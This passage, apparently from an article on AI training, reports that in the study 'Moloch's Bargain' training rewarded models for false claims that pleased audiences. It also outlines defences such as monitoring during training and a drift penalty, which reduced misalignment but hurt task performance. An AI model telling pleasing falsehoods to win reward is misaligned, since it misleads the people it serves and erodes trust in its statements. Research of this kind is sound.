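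None of these changes would stop the dishonesty in *Moloch's Bargain*, where training rewarded false claims because they pleased the audience. El and Zou suggest checking for harmful behaviour during training and suppressing it, though they note that no set of checks can cover every kind. They also cite a defence against emergent misalignment that penalises a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The penalty reduced misalignment but also made the model worse at its task.
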